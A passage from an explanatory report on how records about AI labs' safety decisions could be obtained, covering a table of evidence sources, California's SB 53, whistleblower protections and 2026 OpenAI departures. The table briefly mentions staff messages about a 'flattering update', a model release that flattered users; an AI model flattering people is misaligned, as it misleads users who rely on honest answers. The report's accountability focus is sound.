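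| OpenAI's launch plans from early 2024 | Whether GPT-4o's date moved, and why | Requests by the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT lawsuits |
| Test logs that name each snapshot, with the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Which version staff tested, and whether results came before the decision | A subpoena from California's attorney general, if they bear on an investigation |
| Staff messages about the flattering update | How clearly employees warned their leaders | The demand for records by 42 state attorneys general |
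| Both versions of the Bard evaluation | What Gennai changed | Probably only Google or the reviewers themselves |

A record obtained this way may still not become public. Courts often let companies keep commercial documents sealed, and an attorney general may hold evidence for years before using it at trial.

Disclosure law offers less evidence. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires companies to publish a summary of risks but not the minutes, dated approvals or test logs behind it, and it doesn't apply retroactively to GPT-4, Bard or GPT-4o. Warren and Trahan also asked how many reports staff had made to OpenAI's anonymous hotline. Answers to their questions would help with the missing rate, but a letter from two members of Congress can't force a company to reply.

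SB 53 may help more through its whistleblower protections. Skipping a review that a company's published framework requires can now be illegal in California, so an employee who reports it is better protected than the signatories of the 2024 letter were. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by making restrictive confidentiality agreements unenforceable and letting staff take retaliation claims to federal court. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and AIWI describes it as still moving through Congress.

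Employees still have to judge what they may safely disclose. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information, after the Wall Street Journal reported that three alignment and safety researchers had left. iFeng reports that Achiam, who had left in July, thought OpenAI had explained too little. He thought the public needed to know what kind of information was involved to judge whether the dismissals were justified, though he didn't believe safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets.
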